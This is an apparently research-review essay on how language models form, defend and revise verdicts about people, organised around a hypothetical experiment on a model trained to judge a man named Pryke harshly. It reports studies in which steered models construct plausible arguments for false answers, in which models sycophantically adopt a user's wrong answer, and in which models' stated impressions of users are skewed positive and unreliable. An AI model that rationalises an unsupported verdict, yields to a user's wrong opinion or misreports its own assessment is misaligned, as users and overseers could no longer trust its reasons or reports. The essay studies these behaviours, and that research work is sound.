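One task was to judge whether one word comes before another alphabetically. When pushed towards the wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". Across 30 pairs of words, the push changed the log odds of a correct answer by 6.77 per unit of strength. At that rate, a model that normally gets 95 per cent right would get about 39 per cent right under a half-strength push towards the wrong answer.

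The other task used 30 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, and the effect was nearly as large, at 6.01. The model could often support its answer by choosing which true facts to mention. When asked about toads and frogs, it emphasised their differences when pushed towards "no", and their membership of the same biological group when pushed towards "yes".

A second language model classified the arguments, and it agreed closely with human experts on a sample of 120 answers. A full-strength push against the truth multiplied the odds of a consistent but false argument, relative to a sound one, by about 11 in the alphabet task and 19 in the factual one. But in the factual task, the pushed model also became much more likely to give correct reasons and then an answer that contradicted them.

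Lu and colleagues also had the model critically evaluate 30 debatable statements, such as "Aliens have visited Earth." The push moved the conclusions more than the arguments for them (coefficients of 0.785 and 0.467). At full strength, the arguments were still sound for 20 of the 30 statements when the model was pushed to oppose them, and for 11 when it was pushed to support them. The difference may be due to the choice of statements, since several came from conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which are easier to oppose with good arguments. The effect on reasoning appeared in all eight models tested and was no weaker in the larger ones.

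An artificial push differs in several ways from a judgement learned in training. The experimenters added the same vector whatever the text was about, so the push is much more like a general disposition than a judgement of Pryke in particular. They also used the widest range of strengths over which the model's answers kept changing steadily, and training might produce a far weaker push.

The axis represents agreement as well as valence, so pushing the model towards the negative end should make it less inclined to agree that Pryke is a crook. A low opinion of him would make it more inclined to agree. These experiments therefore don't simulate a low opinion of someone, even a general one.

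They do show that a model can construct a plausible argument for a verdict that no evidence in the prompt supports. That weakens the test of reasons in the table above. A model with a keyed verdict might retrieve "bad" when it reads Pryke's name and then mention the falsified records because they fit. Its explanation would look just like that of a model that had constructed its judgement from the records. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would have to change the records and see whether the verdict changes.

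A low opinion may also spread to other qualities without any steering. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a pilot study in which Claude and GPT-4o read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that Person X thought the man more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated X negatively for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Claude mostly gave the lowest possible rating on all four, while GPT-4o's ratings varied more. The models may have formed one bad opinion of X and applied it to every quality, or they may have rated each quality separately, since someone who thinks X's view is mistaken has a reason to rate X as inaccurate as well as unfair.

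### Verdicts as the evidence comes in

The closest studies of contrary evidence concern strangers described in the prompt. For *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They split each post into segments, showed the segments one at a time to seven open models, and repeatedly measured the probability each model gave to the poster being at fault.

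In one condition, the model only read the segments. In the other, a second model played the poster and told the story in conversation, while the first model replied as an adviser. Models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they were advising than when they only read the segments. The gap was widest early on, when the story was mostly background. As more direct evidence arrived, this bias shrank in the larger models but tended to persist in the smaller ones.

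This bias behaved roughly like a general disposition towards leniency, since it applied to whoever was talking and mattered most while there was little evidence. However, it came from the conversation rather than from training on a verdict, and the models may partly have been staying consistent with their own sympathetic replies. By the end, it increased errors on posters whom Reddit had found at fault and reduced errors on the others, so average accuracy changed clearly for only two of the seven models.

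Some of the simulated posters also blamed themselves when telling their stories, while others defended themselves or kept to the facts. This style made no clear difference to the final verdict, but it changed how the models treated the poster. The models argued against the poster's self-blame, even where it was warranted, on 6 to 20 per cent of turns with self-blaming posters and on at most 5 per cent with the others. A test that recorded only the verdict on Pryke could miss a similar change in how the model writes to or about him.

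Exculpatory evidence can also make a verdict harsher. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant explained the act or expressed remorse. An expert had rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15. These are four of the models:

| Model | Average change in severity | Lighter verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
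|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | +0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Across all 20 models, the statement left the verdict unchanged in 68 to 86 per cent of cases, and 15 of the models became harsher on average. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission, or pointed out that the statement didn't match the other evidence. Both are sensible responses to a statement from someone with an interest in acquittal. Some of the changes may also be random, since the models sampled their answers.

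The defendants were invented, so the models had probably not stored a verdict on any of them, yet they seldom changed their verdicts. If a model trained to condemn Pryke still condemned him after reading about the house, that would therefore be poor evidence of a stored judgement. The experimenter would need to show that the same passage improved the model's verdict on Haske more. Pryke's own account of his motives would also be a worse test than a report from someone with nothing to gain.

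An earlier verdict in the prompt can affect how a model uses new evidence. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave models records of intensive-care patients together with an earlier estimate of the patient's risk. Raising the earlier estimate from 10 to 90 per cent, with the current evidence unchanged, raised the models' own estimates by 26.2 percentage points. Such influence can be rational, since the answer should move by the full 80 points if the evidence is neutral and the earlier estimate fully reliable. But when models revised their estimates after seeing an earlier one, the revision made the prediction worse more often than better.

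When the earlier estimate was held fixed, the models also responded more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matching signs that it was improving. Nobody seems to have tested whether something similar applies to character. If it does, a report of another fraud would change a model's judgement of Pryke more than an equally informative report of honesty, even before any training. The experimenter would then have to compare the trained model with the original on both kinds of report.

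The experimenter should also choose whether the model can see its previous verdict. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) had models decide which of two patients should receive treatment, then added social information, for example that one came from a privileged background and the other from a disadvantaged one. GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5 tended to move towards the disadvantaged patient when the prompt included their first answer, but typically not otherwise. Seeing that answer may have led them to treat the extra sentence as a request to reconsider. If so, asking for a verdict on Pryke before and after the passage about the house could exaggerate its effect. Asking in two separate conversations would avoid this.

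### Changes that aren't evidence

A model's verdict can change because of wording that has little or no bearing on what a person did. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 contested actions from the same Reddit forum, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They added a positive or a negative emotion to each ("Feeling joy, I am buying...") and had seven models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable the action was.

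Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's average rating by 1.21 points, and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. GPT-5.1's average changed by only +0.12 and −0.24, and in two other models negative emotions slightly raised the ratings. In a second dataset, which pairs reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, adding an emotion put the unreasonable claim ahead of the reasonable one in 3 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the emotion. Four people who rated 100 of the Reddit actions showed no comparable pattern. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one.

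Remorse, a negative emotion, raised the rating substantially, and relief, a positive one, could lower it. The models therefore did not merely add the valence of the emotion to the valence of the action. They seem to have treated at least some emotions as information about the person. Someone who feels remorse recognises a wrong, and someone who feels relief may have got away with one. These shifts are better evidence that models construct a verdict from everything in the prompt than that valence affects the verdict directly, although both could happen.

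Changing who tells the story reverses a model's moral verdict more often than small changes in wording do. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), shifting the point of view while keeping the conflict the same reversed 24.3 per cent of verdicts, compared with 10.8 per cent for cues meant to persuade and 7.5 per cent for surface edits. The models' verdicts varied in 4 to 13 per cent of cases even when the text was unchanged, so the surface edits may have had no effect.

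The passage about Pryke's house therefore needs a control. It mentions an accident and drowned passengers, and those words might make the verdict on Pryke worse while his gift makes it better. The experimenter could use a second passage, with nearly the same words, in which Pryke's neighbour sells his own house and pays the families. Any difference in the verdict between the two passages would then come mainly from who made the gift.

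A prompt may also contain somebody's opinion, and a model can adopt it without weighing any evidence. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens with multiple-choice science questions. They kept questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly when the prompt contained no opinion but got wrong when the user stated a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". Then, one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the last token with those from the run without the opinion.

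The replacement began to restore the right answer at about layer 12 of 32. They also tested when the model normally retrieves an answer, by swapping the letters of two options so that the correct letter changed without any opinion in the prompt. In this test, the replacement had almost no effect before layer 17. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer, and changes which answer it retrieves.

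A few early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Removing them eliminated most of the agreement with the user and hardly affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. The same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so they weren't just copying the user's words. In Mistral and Gemma models, the signal was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads mattered, and several of these seemed to suppress the model's first answer.

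If judgements work the same way, a user's remark that Pryke was a decent man could redirect the model before it retrieved its own verdict, leaving the stored verdict intact. This is inferred from a study of factual questions in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study selected cases where the model gave in, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The passage about the house contains no verdict for the model to adopt. An experimenter could compare its effect with the effects of the bare opinion and a bare expression of doubt. If all three softened the verdict equally, the model might only be yielding to the user.

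### Would a general harshness resist correction?

Suppose the training has made the model judge everyone more harshly. It might start with a worse verdict on everyone but give evidence as much weight as before. Or it might interpret the evidence differently, so that a gift looks like an attempt to buy silence.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, provide a formula for the first possibility. They treat steering as a change in a model's prior belief and the contents of the prompt as evidence. The log odds that the model behaves in some way, such as answering as a moral nihilist would, are then

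log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, b is the model's starting tendency, N is the number of examples of that behaviour in the prompt, and γ measures how much the examples count. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. In Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples, predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths that the researchers hadn't used to fit the formula.

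In Pryke's case, the behaviour in the formula is calling someone decent, and the examples are favourable passages. A general harshness then acts like negative steering. With the illustrative values γ = 1 and α = 0.5, enough favourable passages outweigh the harshness. If the log odds start at −2, the model changes its verdict when √N exceeds 2, which takes more than four passages. If they start at −4, it takes more than 16.

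By the same formula, a harsh disposition might matter little in a clear case. Subtracting 2 from the log odds lowers a 50 per cent chance of a favourable verdict to 12 per cent, but lowers a 99.8 per cent chance only to 98.5. A model that became slightly harsher about everyone might condemn people with ambiguous records much more often and still speak well of a dentist with a long history of good works.

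The second possibility makes the judgement harder to correct. If harshness halves γ and leaves the starting point at −2, the model needs more than 16 passages instead of four, as many as if its starting point had doubled. If the model treats every gift as a sign of guilt, γ is negative and more passages lower the odds of a favourable verdict. An experimenter could distinguish the two possibilities by giving the original and trained models increasing numbers of favourable passages about several people and plotting the log odds of a favourable verdict. A lower starting point would move the whole curve down, while a biased reading would make it flatter.

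The main evidence that a stored judgement biases how a model reads evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, whose steered models chose true facts that suited the steering. The evidence that it only changes the model's starting point is the success of Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which adds the effects of steering and evidence together. Neither result settles which would happen with Pryke. Bigelow and colleagues' examples showed the model how to answer, and all pointed the same way, whereas a passage about a person needs interpretation. Lu and colleagues measured the arguments a model wrote, and didn't test whether steering changed the weight of new evidence. Both studies also used steering, so it is still an inference that a disposition left by training would behave in either way.

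A general disposition might also disappear when the model adopts another character. Instructions to play an evil persona could reverse the preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found, and milder instructions also change moral verdicts. In nearly all models, Wu's simulated jurors judged the same cases more harshly when their profiles were conservative than when they were liberal. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), two models' ratings of how wrong various acts are depended on the user's stated occupation. With some occupations, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing. The effects varied between acts and between models, so changing the persona or user doesn't simply make a model more lenient or more severe.

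But some tendencies survive a change of persona. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) had models judge moral dilemmas while playing people of different ages, classes, countries and personalities. Human ratings centred on the neutral midpoint between blaming the story's author and blaming the other party. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick blamed the author more, on average, in every persona group and with no persona. Only Qwen3-235B lacked this skew. A persona can therefore shift a model's ratings without removing an underlying bias, and a harshness left by training might survive in the same way.

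A lenient persona might also change only what the model reports. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that models asked for their impression of a user tended strongly towards positive answers, which made the answers unreliable, and it used probes trained on the activations instead. If a model playing a forgiving priest says that Pryke is a decent man, the experimenter should check whether the valence at his name has changed too, and whether the model, still in that role, now writes him as warm a reference as it writes for Haske.
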